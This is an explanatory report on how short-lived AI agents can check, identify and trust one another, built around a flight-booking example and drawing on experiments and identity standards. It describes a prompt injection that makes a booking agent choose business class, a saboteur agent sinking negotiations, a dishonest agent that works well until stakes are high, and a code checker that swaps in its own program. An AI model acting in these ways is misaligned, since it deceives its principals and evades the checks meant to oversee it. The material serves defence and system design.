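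However, common training helps less than it may seem to. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from 75%. In the other games it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal. The model behaved as if the copies shared a convention when they did not. Copies also can't see each other's private information or unfinished work, so two copies of a strong programmer can still produce code that doesn't fit together. And if copies agree because they share a blind spot, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

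A team of different models loses some of these shared habits. In the maze experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did no better with the stronger GPT-4.1 than with a copy of itself, but it improved with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A mixed team can still be worth using if its models have different strengths. Zhang's mixed teams found the contradiction in the software task more often than teams of three Sols did. *TeamBench* (2026) tested 13 models and found that teams rarely beat a single agent on average, but that a team of models from several providers could match the best single-provider team at about half the cost.

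A mixed team can make up for some of what it lost by agreeing on conventions before it starts. The Hanabi players did better with a written guide, and the weak maze solvers did better after o3 explained how to name the squares. The traveller's agent and the airline's agent could likewise settle whether "3/4" means 3 April or 4 March before either books a seat. That would prevent confusion about the date, but it wouldn't ensure that the airline's agent had reported the fare correctly.

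## How much should agents check each other's work?

Suppose the airline's agent reports a fare, which the traveller's agent could confirm on the airline's website. The check takes time and money and might miss a mistake. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how reliable the partner is, how much harm a mistake would do, and how likely the check is to catch one. In experiments, some agents kept checking partners that were always right, while others followed their colleagues even when all of them were wrong.

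### When a check pays for itself

The delegation threshold used the gain from good work (G), the loss from bad work (L) and the probability of good work (p). Suppose a check costs c and catches a share d of bad work, and that the agent discards what it catches, so the discarded work brings neither gain nor loss.

Without a check, delegating brings pG − (1 − p)L on average. With one, it brings

pG − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c,

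because only the mistakes that the check misses still do harm. The difference between the two is (1 − p)dL − c, so checking pays when

(1 − p)dL > c.

In the earlier flight example, G = €10 and L = €90. If a check costs €2 and catches every mistake, and the agency's agent is right 80% of the time, the traveller loses an average of €10 per booking without the check (8 − 18) and gains €6 with it (8 − 2). If the agent is right 99% of the time, the traveller gains an average of €9 without the check and €7.90 with it. The two options are equal when 1 − p = 2/90, so checking is worth the €2 only if the agent's reliability is below about 97.8%.

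A check also allows the use of less reliable partners. Without one, delegation is profitable only if the agency's agent is right more than 90% of the time. With the perfect €2 check, it is profitable when 10p exceeds 2, which means a reliability above 20%. Weaker checks lower the required reliability by much less.

| Share of bad work the check catches | Delegating with a check beats not delegating if reliability is above | Checking beats not checking if reliability is below |
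|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 97.8% |
| 80% | 71.4% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 95.6% |
| 20% | 90.2% | 88.9% |

A check that catches only 20% of mistakes is never the best choice here, because any partner worth using with that check is also worth using without it.

The rule covers a single job. In a longer-lived team, a check also shows how reliable the partner is, which can reduce the need for later checks. A team that disbands after one booking can't use that information, so a check is worthwhile only if its benefit to that booking justifies the effort.

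### Checks can spoil good work

The rule also assumes that a check passes all good work. If it wrongly rejects a share f, the agent loses pfG on average, and checking pays only when

(1 − p)dL > c + pfG.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a strict checker, a coding agent that reviewed 300 short programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs, but it rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). In most of the runs where it used its tools, it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that, so its tests couldn't show whether the original worked. At this false-alarm rate, checking in the flight example would stop being worthwhile at a reliability of 95.8% instead of 97.8%.

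A reviewer that is allowed to rewrite the work can do more damage. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review each other's drafts and their own. The reviewer could read the code but not run it, and it submitted the final version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Sound drafts broken | Problems solved, before and after review |
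|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 was the weaker writer, and its reviews made Claude's work worse because Claude's drafts had few errors to fix and many correct solutions that a review could break. Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts helped the most, but that setup cost $0.44 a problem, while Claude working alone cost $0.23 and solved slightly more, so it was the better choice for anyone free to choose the writer. Newer models have since replaced both, but the same thing can happen whenever a weaker agent makes the final decision on a stronger one's work.

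### Why a copy makes a weaker checker

Suppose a checker answers the question itself and objects if its answer differs from the worker's. It misses a mistake only when it gives the same wrong answer. If it fails on half the questions the worker got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, it catches 83% of the worker's mistakes. A copy of the worker might fail on 90% of those questions and give the same wrong answer in 90% of those cases, so it would catch only 19% of the mistakes, too few to be worth €2 in the flight example.

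Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key or from unusually tempting wrong answers, but a checker that falls for the same tempting answer will still miss the mistake.

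Lu, Teehan and colleagues (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025) tested how 37 models check answers to nine kinds of problem. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or from another model in their family. They also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Results improved most when the checker came from a different family than the model it checked.

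Shared mistakes are one reason that self-checks add little. Another is that newer reasoning models often check their work while solving a problem, so a second look by the same model has fewer easy mistakes left to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from one family of these newer models, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. Self-review can still be useful when the first attempt was careless or unlucky. GPT-5.5, for example, fixed 21 of its own 33 faulty drafts.

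How much checking helps also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that checks helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, and less with factual questions, where the checker needs to know the same facts as the worker. For example, any competent agent can compare the date on a ticket with the date the traveller asked for, but it needs the airline's data to check whether there was a cheaper seat.

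If an agent can run two checks, using a different model for each may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of them, while one by Opus and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show how well Opus finds the mistakes it makes naturally.

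Using a different kind of AI system doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models as graders and found that both tended to misjudge the same work. For the traveller's agent, checking the airline's own booking record is probably more useful than asking a second model.

### How much agents check in practice

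Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by making agents pay for checks. In the experiment's game, four agents try to escape from a room with a four-part password. Each agent has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. For the other puzzles, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can:

- pass;
- spend one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it; or
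- volunteer a complete password.

The right password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. An agent that escapes keeps its remaining coins as its score.

Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, was a script that gave right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. Nobody told the other agents when D was wrong, so they had to infer it from conflicting endorsements or the death of a volunteer.

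Some models check more than others regardless of their partner. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which knew nothing about earlier games. If the model checked less than its memoryless version, Chen counted the difference as trust. The table gives the average total number of checks the three agents made per game, in games where D was right.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in the first game only |
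|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When their partner was always right, the first four models cut their checks by roughly 60–85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks by less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost as much as before.

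Chen argues that the models had not simply learned that checks cost coins, because D's record affected how often they checked. When D failed in the fourth and fifth games after three good ones, Opus averaged 2.51 checks instead of 1.33, and Sonnet 2.87 instead of 2.20. A single failure in the first game had a less consistent effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked about as much as if it had no memory, but Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect partner.

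After that early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% when it had no memory. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet kept directing about a quarter of their checks at D, so they also treated teammates who had made no mistakes with suspicion. Targeted checks take less work if only D is unreliable. Wider checks would make more sense if the mistake came from something the whole team relied on, such as a faulty database.

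The timing of failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D when D failed in the first two games, but only 24% when D failed in the first and fifth. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen concludes that clustered failures leave more lasting suspicion than failures spread apart. The evidence is mixed, because when the two failures came together in the fourth and fifth games, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, though that average is lowered by the three games before D had failed.

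Too much checking reduced survival. Across the games in which D sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.61 checks per game and volunteered a password about half as often as GPT-5.1. Only 44% of its agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 scored highest on every schedule, but 68% of its deaths happened because nobody had volunteered, as did 99% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

The game's rules partly explain this. The team loses one agent after a wrong password, and also after a round in which nobody volunteers, so waiting makes the team no safer unless it learns something. But when an agent is about to make an irreversible payment, waiting may do much less harm than a wrong decision. In the checking rule, c should include any harm from delay.

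### The first meeting

The memoryless version is more relevant to short-lived teams, because its agents have no history with one another. The six models ranged from 1.94 to 6.16 checks per game. All six faced the same puzzles, coins and risks, so they can't all have been checking the right amount. How closely an agent checks a stranger's work may therefore depend more on which model the agent runs on than on the quality of the work.

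The team may also disband before anyone has earned less scrutiny. Chen's agents needed a few games with a reliable partner before they cut back on checking. One Opus agent explained its decision by citing a pattern from games 3 to 10. If the same model joined a new team for every job, it would average nearly five checks each time and never get down to 1.33, however reliable its partners were. An operator could avoid some of these checks by telling its agent what the checking rule recommends, but applying the rule would still require an estimate of p from somewhere other than the team's own history.

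The baseline is only a rough guide to how agents treat strangers from another company, since three of the four players were copies of the same model. GPT-5.1's memoryless agents aimed only 7% of their checks at D, partly because they tended to start at the top of the list and D always held the last puzzles.

Chen ran each model only five times with the always-reliable partner and ten times with each schedule of failures. The puzzles involved one- and two-digit arithmetic, the game had one set of payoffs, and newer models have replaced all six models tested. The experiment therefore shows that models can differ greatly in how they check, but its numbers don't predict how much today's agents would check a flight booking.

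### When agents follow colleagues who are wrong

Agents may not use their peers' track records even when they have them. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a record of five rounds in which one peer had always been right and another always wrong. The models then answered a new question after seeing both peers' answers and reasoning. These are the results for one model, Qwen 2.5-3B, on mathematics problems after training on this kind of task.

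| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 64.9% |
| The reliable peer right, the unreliable peer wrong | 86.5% |
| The reliable peer wrong, the unreliable peer right | 81.1% |
| Both peers wrong | 48.7% |

The model's accuracy fell only a little when the peers swapped roles. It should have fallen sharply if the model had relied on their records, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that it was judging mainly by superficial features of the current answers. When both peers were wrong, the model did worse than it would have done alone, so even if it could recognise good reasoning whoever had written it, it was often accepting bad reasoning too. When both peers were wrong and gave answers without reasoning, its accuracy fell to 5.4%.

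These were very small models, but larger ones can also give in when outnumbered, as Claude Opus 5.5 did over the required software test. Agreement among agents is weak evidence if each has seen what the others concluded. Song describes a small pilot in which reviewers who could see earlier verdicts merely confirmed them. A checker is more useful if it reaches its own conclusion before seeing anyone else's.

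Zhou and colleagues' remedy separates the two judgements. The model first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the history. The method helped most when three of four peers gave deliberately misleading answers. On difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 90% to 100%, though the test had only 40 questions. When peers merely varied in ability, the method sometimes made strong models worse.

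Relying on past performance also creates a weakness. When a previously reliable peer gave a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% under this method. A dishonest agent could exploit this by doing good work until the stakes were high.

### Turning trust into better decisions

Agents may also correctly identify an untrustworthy colleague but fail to act on that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 deals in a row, each needing four votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents scored their trust in one another and carried the scores into the next.

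In the study's main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5% of cases by the fifth negotiation. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. In many failed negotiations, a deal acceptable to every honest agent was voted down because one of them held out for better terms and joined the saboteur in voting no. That agent usually knew whom to distrust but rarely noticed that, with the saboteur voting no, its own vote would decide the outcome.

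When Sarker and colleagues added instructions on how to use the trust scores, Grok-4.1-Fast reached agreement 9 to 23 percentage points more often than without scores. The same instructions with random scores produced no significant gain, so the agents needed both accurate scores and advice on using them. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited much less, although its scores were often more accurate.

Likewise, a better estimate of p in the checking rule is useful only if it changes what the agent does. An agent might conclude that a partner is right only 80% of the time and still skip the €2 check. Giving the agent the rule along with the estimate could help, but the results for Gemini suggest that some models would ignore the advice.

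### How errors spread through a team

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for how mistakes add up in a team in which a central agent checks everyone's part. Suppose each of n agents makes a mistake with probability e, and the central agent catches a share d of the mistakes. If one uncaught mistake ruins the result, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ.

If ten agents are each wrong 5% of the time and any uncaught mistake makes the team fail, the team fails 40% of the time when nobody checks. If the central agent catches half the mistakes, the team fails 22% of the time, and if it catches 80%, about 10%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the central agent adds none of its own. If all ten agents and the central agent run on the same model, the central agent may catch a much smaller share of the mistakes that the agents have in common.

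*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared team structures in 260 combinations of model, structure and task. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator reviewed the agents' work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

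| Structure | Tasks completed | Extra effort compared with one agent | Errors due to poor coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | None | None |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 0% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 1.8% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 12.4% |

The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' activity. They did not significantly predict how well a team performed once the analysis took other features into account. Measured by failed tasks, errors grew only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

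Review reduced some kinds of error. Agents in independent teams left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralised teams. But all the team structures had the same total reasoning budget, so coordination left less of it for the task. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate questions, but 50% lower on a planning task in which each step depended on the last.

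A central checker must also be able to see the work it is checking. If the agency's agent ignored a cheaper flight, the ticket could still pass every check the traveller's agent can make.

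## How can an agent that exists for minutes show who it is?

The traveller's agent can find a wrong date by checking a ticket, but it can't tell who made the mistake or who owes the refund unless it knows whom it is dealing with. An impostor can write any name in a message, so the agent needs evidence of identity that ordinary software can verify before the model reads the message. Companies have used such evidence for years to identify their own servers and programs, and engineers are now adapting it to agents. It can show which organisation runs an agent and which program is running, but not whether the agent will find a good flight.

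### What "who" can mean

When the agency's agent asks the airline's agent for a seat, there are six things the airline could want to know about it.

| Level of identity | In the flight example | Does the airline's agent need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The booking agency | Yes, to know whose contract applies and whom to bill |
| Software | The agency's booking program and its version | Rarely, unless a version has a known fault |
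| Model version | The AI model that the program uses | Rarely, for the same reason |
| Instance | The copy that is handling this booking | Yes, but a random number is enough |
| Role | Buyer of tickets | Yes, with proof that the agency gave it this role |
| Principal | The agency, which is buying for a traveller | The agency's name from the start, the traveller's only to issue the ticket |

An instance number lets the airline distinguish this booking from the agency's other bookings and block a single copy that misbehaves. The traveller's agent has more reason to ask about the software and the model, because it relies on the agency's agent to choose a flight, and a test result applies only to the version tested.

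Flanagan argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that what a service needs to know about an agent depends on why it asks. It may want to settle who is liable, serve agents more efficiently, keep out attackers, or protect a business that depends on people seeing advertisements. Some of these purposes may require no identity. Flanagan adds that knowing which software made a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and that an agent can prove it has permission without naming the person who granted it.

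People commonly give an agent their own password, for both personal and company accounts, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When a traveller does this, the airline sees only the traveller's account and may struggle to tell the agent from a human. If the agent books the wrong flight, the airline's records will show that the traveller booked it.

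### An identity that lasts five minutes

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for identifying workloads, which are running programs. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which develops internet standards, treats an AI agent as a workload and builds on SPIFFE. Suppose the agency runs SPIRE, a widely used implementation of the standard. A new copy of its booking agent gets an identity as follows.

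1. **Registration.** Before any agent runs, the agency writes a rule. It might say that any process started from a particular software package, under a particular system account, is the agency's "booking-agent".
2. **Attestation.** The new instance asks a helper program on the same machine for an identity. It doesn't need a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and looks up its package and account. The helper has already proved to the agency's issuer which machine it is on.
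3. **Issue.** If the facts match the rule, the instance receives a private key and a certificate. The certificate, which the issuer has signed, connects the name "booking-agent" to that key for a short time.
4. **Verification.** The airline's software checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time. It also makes the instance sign something new with the private key, so a copy of the certificate alone is useless.
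5. **Expiry.** The helper renews the certificate while the instance runs. When the instance ends, renewal stops and the last certificate soon expires.

By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour and its signed tokens last five minutes, but operators can change both periods. With five-minute certificates, an agent that spends twenty minutes on a booking would use at least four.

Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage from theft. Someone who copies a five-minute certificate and its key can impersonate the agent for five minutes at most. Many agents instead carry a long-lived API key, a secret string that a service accepts from whoever presents it. As NIST points out, such a key doesn't prove identity, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A short lifetime helps less against an attacker who takes over the running instance, because the operating system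 still identifies the process as the right one and the helper keeps renewing the agent's certificate.

The fourth step works only if the airline already has the agency's public key and knows that the key belongs to the agency. An airline and an agency with a contract can exchange keys when they sign it. But the traveller's agent may have no prior information about the agency. SPIFFE lets a new instance prove that it belongs to an organisation only if the other party already knows that organisation.

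### The software or the running copy?

OAuth, the standard that lets one application use a person's account on another, usually identifies the application. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, explains that this is too coarse for agents because a platform registers a single identifier and runs many instances under it, perhaps one for each user or task. The services they contact receive only the platform's identifier. If one of the agency's 1,000 instances reserves seats without paying for them, an airline that sees only the shared identifier has to block all 1,000 or none.

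SPIFFE can leave the same gap. Operators usually give every copy of a program the same name, and the operating system tracks processes, each of which may run many agents' conversations at once. McGuinness's *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients* adds that the copies often run on a customer's computers rather than the vendor's. An identifier for the software may therefore point to the company that wrote the agent, when the airline needs to find the company that ran it.

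McGuinness proposes that an attester give each instance an identifier, which services would see in the agent's access token. The identifier would be unique among that attester's instances and stay the same throughout the instance's life. The attester could not reassign it while anyone might need it to investigate the original instance. The attester also could not derive it from the instance's cryptographic key, because keys change. If the agency's agent changed its key every five minutes, a key-based identifier would make one agent look like four in the airline's records.

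The attester could also state which platform and model the instance uses, and pass on evidence about the computer it runs on. These statements are optional, and the airline may have only the agency's word for them because the attester is typically the platform itself. The model statement covers the main model in the instance's configuration, but the instance may send some operations to other models. If the main model changes, the attester has to issue new evidence before the instance can get more tokens, but a token issued before the change might still work for a while.

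The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) deals with such changes by tying a short-lived identity to verifiable claims, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model, and checking them again at every critical operation. An airline that did this would notice if the agent changed between asking for a fare and paying for it. SpruceID, which sells identity software, recommends combining an organisation's lasting identity with permissions that last only for a task. The two proposals are compatible if the instance's identity ends with the booking and someone keeps a record of which organisation it belonged to.

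At a joint session in San Francisco in November 2026, members of the IETF groups responsible for OAuth and for workload identity discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. According to Flanagan, the community had not always been precise about which of the two an identifier refers to. Sub-agents make the ambiguity harder to ignore, because a service may need to know about the sub-agent, the agent that started it, or only the authority behind the request. Flanagan warns against assuming that everyone in a transaction needs all of this information.

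### What Agent Cards, credentials and attestation prove

The traveller's agent has to find the agency's agent before it can check any certificate. In A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google introduced for agents from different organisations, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard address that lists the agent's identity, skills and contact details. The publisher can sign the card, which shows that the holder of a particular key published it and that nobody has altered it since. But as Hu and Rong point out, the signature doesn't make the contents true. An agency could write "finds the cheapest fare" on the signed card of an agent that favours fares with a commission. The card also describes a service, so it doesn't identify which of the agency's thousand instances is replying.

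A verifiable credential contains a statement by someone other than the agent. For example, a regulator might sign a statement that a travel agency is licensed. The agency's agent presents the credential, and the traveller's agent checks the regulator's signature, the expiry date, whether the regulator has withdrawn the credential, and whether the presenter controls the key named in it. A model can't produce the regulator's signature, however persuasive its text. But the regulator may have been careless, or slow to withdraw a licence after complaints. Hu and Rong also warn against applying a credential outside its field. A licence to sell travel, for instance, is weak evidence that an agent searches fares well.

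Remote attestation provides evidence about the software itself. As a program loads, a protected part of the computer's hardware calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the program does. It signs the hash together with a random number the other side has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old signed hash. The other side then checks that the hash matches that of the version it expects. The agency could use this to show that it is running exactly the program an independent laboratory tested.

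The laboratory's result may still not apply. If the model runs on another company's servers, attesting the agency's program doesn't show which model is answering. Instructions that the program receives after loading don't change its hash unless the designers measure them too. Hu and Rong add that the protected hardware can have flaws, and that an agent can correctly prove that it followed a harmful policy.

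| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE certificate | The agency's system recognised this process as its booking agent | Whether the agency is honest, and often which copy is running |
| Signed Agent Card | The key's holder published this description | Whether the description is true |
| Verifiable credential | The issuer made this statement about the holder | Whether the issuer was right, and whether the statement is still true |
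| Remote attestation | This program loaded on this kind of hardware | Whether the program works well, and what it has read since |

An agent can pass all these checks and still do harm. Suppose the agency's agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to choose business class, and follows it. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material that a model reads. The agent's code, model and key have not changed, so its identity is still valid. A valid identity doesn't make good work any more likely, though the traveller's agent can use it to find relevant test results or a company that will pay compensation.

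### Six bases of trust

Knowing an agent's identity leaves much about it uncertain, so agents need other grounds for relying on one another. Hu and Rong compared the protocols proposed in 2025 and sorted these grounds into six kinds. They call a credential or endorsement a "Brief."

| Basis | What the traveller's agent could rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A regulator's credential | It depends on the issuer and may be out of date |
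| Claim | The agency's own Agent Card | The agency can exaggerate |
| Proof | Attestation, or a signed record of the fare search | It shows what the agent did, not whether that served the traveller |
| Stake | A deposit that the agency loses if it cheats | Someone has to detect the cheating and judge it |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | It takes time to build, and people can fake ratings |
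| Constraint | A spending limit that the agent can't exceed | It limits the harm but may also block a good booking |

A zero-knowledge proof can show more than a signed record can. It is a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The agency could in principle use one to prove that it had offered the cheapest fare in its database while keeping its contracts secret. But such proofs take time and computing power, and someone has to define "cheapest" exactly. The database might also leave out a cheaper airline.

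Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis is enough, partly because each depends on something that another can supply. The agency that could gain €40 by steering a traveller to a more expensive ticket shows how this works. Suppose it has put down a deposit S, which it loses if someone catches it cheating, and that the probability of this is q. Cheating then brings an average of 40 − qS, so the deposit deters the agency only if

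S > 40/q.

If the chance of catching the agency is 10%, the deposit has to exceed €400, which may be more than the ticket costs. If a signed record of the search raises that chance to 80%, any deposit over €50 is enough. A spending limit can also help by capping how much extra the agency can make the traveller pay.

A deposit also won't stop someone willing to lose it in order to do damage, and it can't undo the harm from a single disastrous action. Large deposits favour rich companies. Hu and Rong therefore suggest deposits that grow with an agent's privileges and the harm it could do.

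They would also adjust the rest of the evidence to the stakes, at four levels:

- For searches and other tasks that change nothing, the agent's own claims and any available credentials are enough.
- For small, reversible payments, the agent needs a signed instruction, narrow permissions, a lasting record and perhaps a small deposit.
- For actions with serious consequences, it needs strong proof, such as attestation or agreement among several independent validators. A good reputation can help it win the job but can't replace the proof.
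- Where lives are at risk, people have to approve actions, and an organisation has to accept liability.

The traveller's agent would start at the lowest level when it asked for fares. The platform would have to stop the agent before it bought a non-refundable ticket and require better evidence. Hu and Rong want software to enforce this step, since an agent compromised by a prompt injection can't judge its own level of risk.

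Their argument rests on comparing designs, not on experiments with combined systems under attack. Combining several kinds of evidence can give false security if they share a source. If the agency's platform issues the instance's identity, reports its model and keeps the record of its search, an attacker who controls that platform can falsify all three. A regulator's credential or a limit that the traveller's bank enforces would add more protection, because neither depends on the platform.

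A team that lasts twenty minutes can't use all six equally well. Credentials and constraints can work from the first message if someone has set them up in advance. Reputation needs an identity that outlasts the booking. That identity is usually the operator's, although some developers propose giving agents lasting identities in public blockchain registries.

### Where the standards stand

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

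In its first blog post on the responses, in August, NIST recommended building on SPIFFE, OAuth and other existing standards. It also observed that many organisations use short-lived agents, but not all of them realise that the credentials should be short-lived too. On 27 October, Booth and three colleagues published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which NIST had announced in August as an account of the principles that agent identity and authorisation need. Both posts are non-binding guidance. NIST still plans further publications and an online resource hub.

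NIST's project covers less than the flight example requires. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project doesn't aim to identify external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. It is therefore more useful to the agency managing its own thousand instances than to a traveller's agent that meets an unknown agency. NIST regards consumers' agents as the harder case because companies have little or no control over how those agents identify themselves.

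In July 2026, the IETF group on workload identity was still revising its format for credentials and hoped to finish before the November meeting. McGuinness's proposal for instance identifiers is also at the IETF, but as an individual draft with no official standing, and it expires on 5 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Developers can already use SPIFFE and OAuth, but they can't yet count on other companies to recognise an identifier for a single instance.

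The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, is working on the case that NIST leaves out. In March 2026 the identity company Vouched donated a framework to the foundation, which renamed it Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) in April. The framework uses verifiable credentials and decentralised identifiers, which let an organisation prove control of an identifier without relying on one central authority. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of support. Companies can start with the identifiers they already have, then add decentralised identifiers and revocable credentials, and finally manage an agent's identity throughout its life with permanent records.

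When the foundation announced the new name, a task force from several organisations was refining the specification and building prototypes. Early demonstrations had shown agents making purchases for identified customers. The foundation says that organisations can verify one another's agents without prior arrangement. This may be true of checking signatures, but the traveller's agent would still have to decide whether to trust the issuer of the agency's credential. Two strangers need at least one issuer that both accept, and a technical standard alone can't provide one.

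### What an identifier can reveal about its user

Flanagan also uses a flight to explain the risk to privacy. Someone who tracks a person's browsing may learn that they visited several airlines' websites, but someone who sees the instructions to their agent may learn that they have a medical condition, a limited budget, and a job interview they want to hide from their employer. No company in the transaction necessarily needs all of this information. But if the agent's identifiers let different services recognise the same user, those services can combine what each has learned.

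A service can recognise an agent without learning who uses it. If each booking uses a new instance with a new random identifier, two airlines can't use that identifier to link one traveller's bookings. This protection is weaker for a personal assistant that runs for weeks, because under McGuinness's rules it would keep the same identifier throughout. The protection can also fail when the operator has few customers. For example, a traveller who runs an agent on a home computer is also its operator, so the operator's name identifies the traveller.

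Another answer is selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a credential reveal some of the statements in it and withhold the rest. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* include a credential format with this option. A traveller's agent could use it to show that the traveller qualifies for a senior fare without giving a date of birth. However, if the agent shows the same signed credential to two airlines, they can match the signature even if they see no personal details in common. An issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of single-use credentials, but the traveller's name or payment card may still connect the bookings.

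Others argue that too little identification is also dangerous. Two industry coalitions told NIST that trust in agents' transactions will erode without strong accountability, especially when the stakes are high. According to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, they want lasting logs, clear attribution of actions, and a way to audit the link between an agent's identity and the people behind it. SpruceID wants every working agent's identifier to trace back to a responsible legal person.

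These demands can be met without every airline knowing every traveller. The company that runs the traveller's agent could give the airline a pseudonym, keep a record of who it belongs to, and open that record only in a dispute. Similarly, Hu and Rong would accept pseudonyms where little is at stake, and otherwise require a legal identity or a pseudonym that still allows someone to seek a remedy. The arrangement gives the company that keeps the record a lot of power, because it knows what every customer asked for and could leak or sell that information. If it deletes the record too soon, nobody can trace the pseudonym to the traveller.

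## Can reputation work when the agents do not last?

Reputation can work among short-lived agents if the record belongs to something that outlasts them, such as the company that runs them. A single instance rarely does enough jobs to earn a record of its own. But people can fake a lasting record or abandon a bad one. In less than four months, one public registry for agents filled up with ratings from apparently coordinated accounts.

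### How many clean jobs does trust take?

Suppose the traveller's agent knows nothing about the agency's agent and treats every reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After n jobs without a failure, the expected reliability is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

| Clean jobs | Expected reliability |
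|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.90 |
| 98 | 0.99 |

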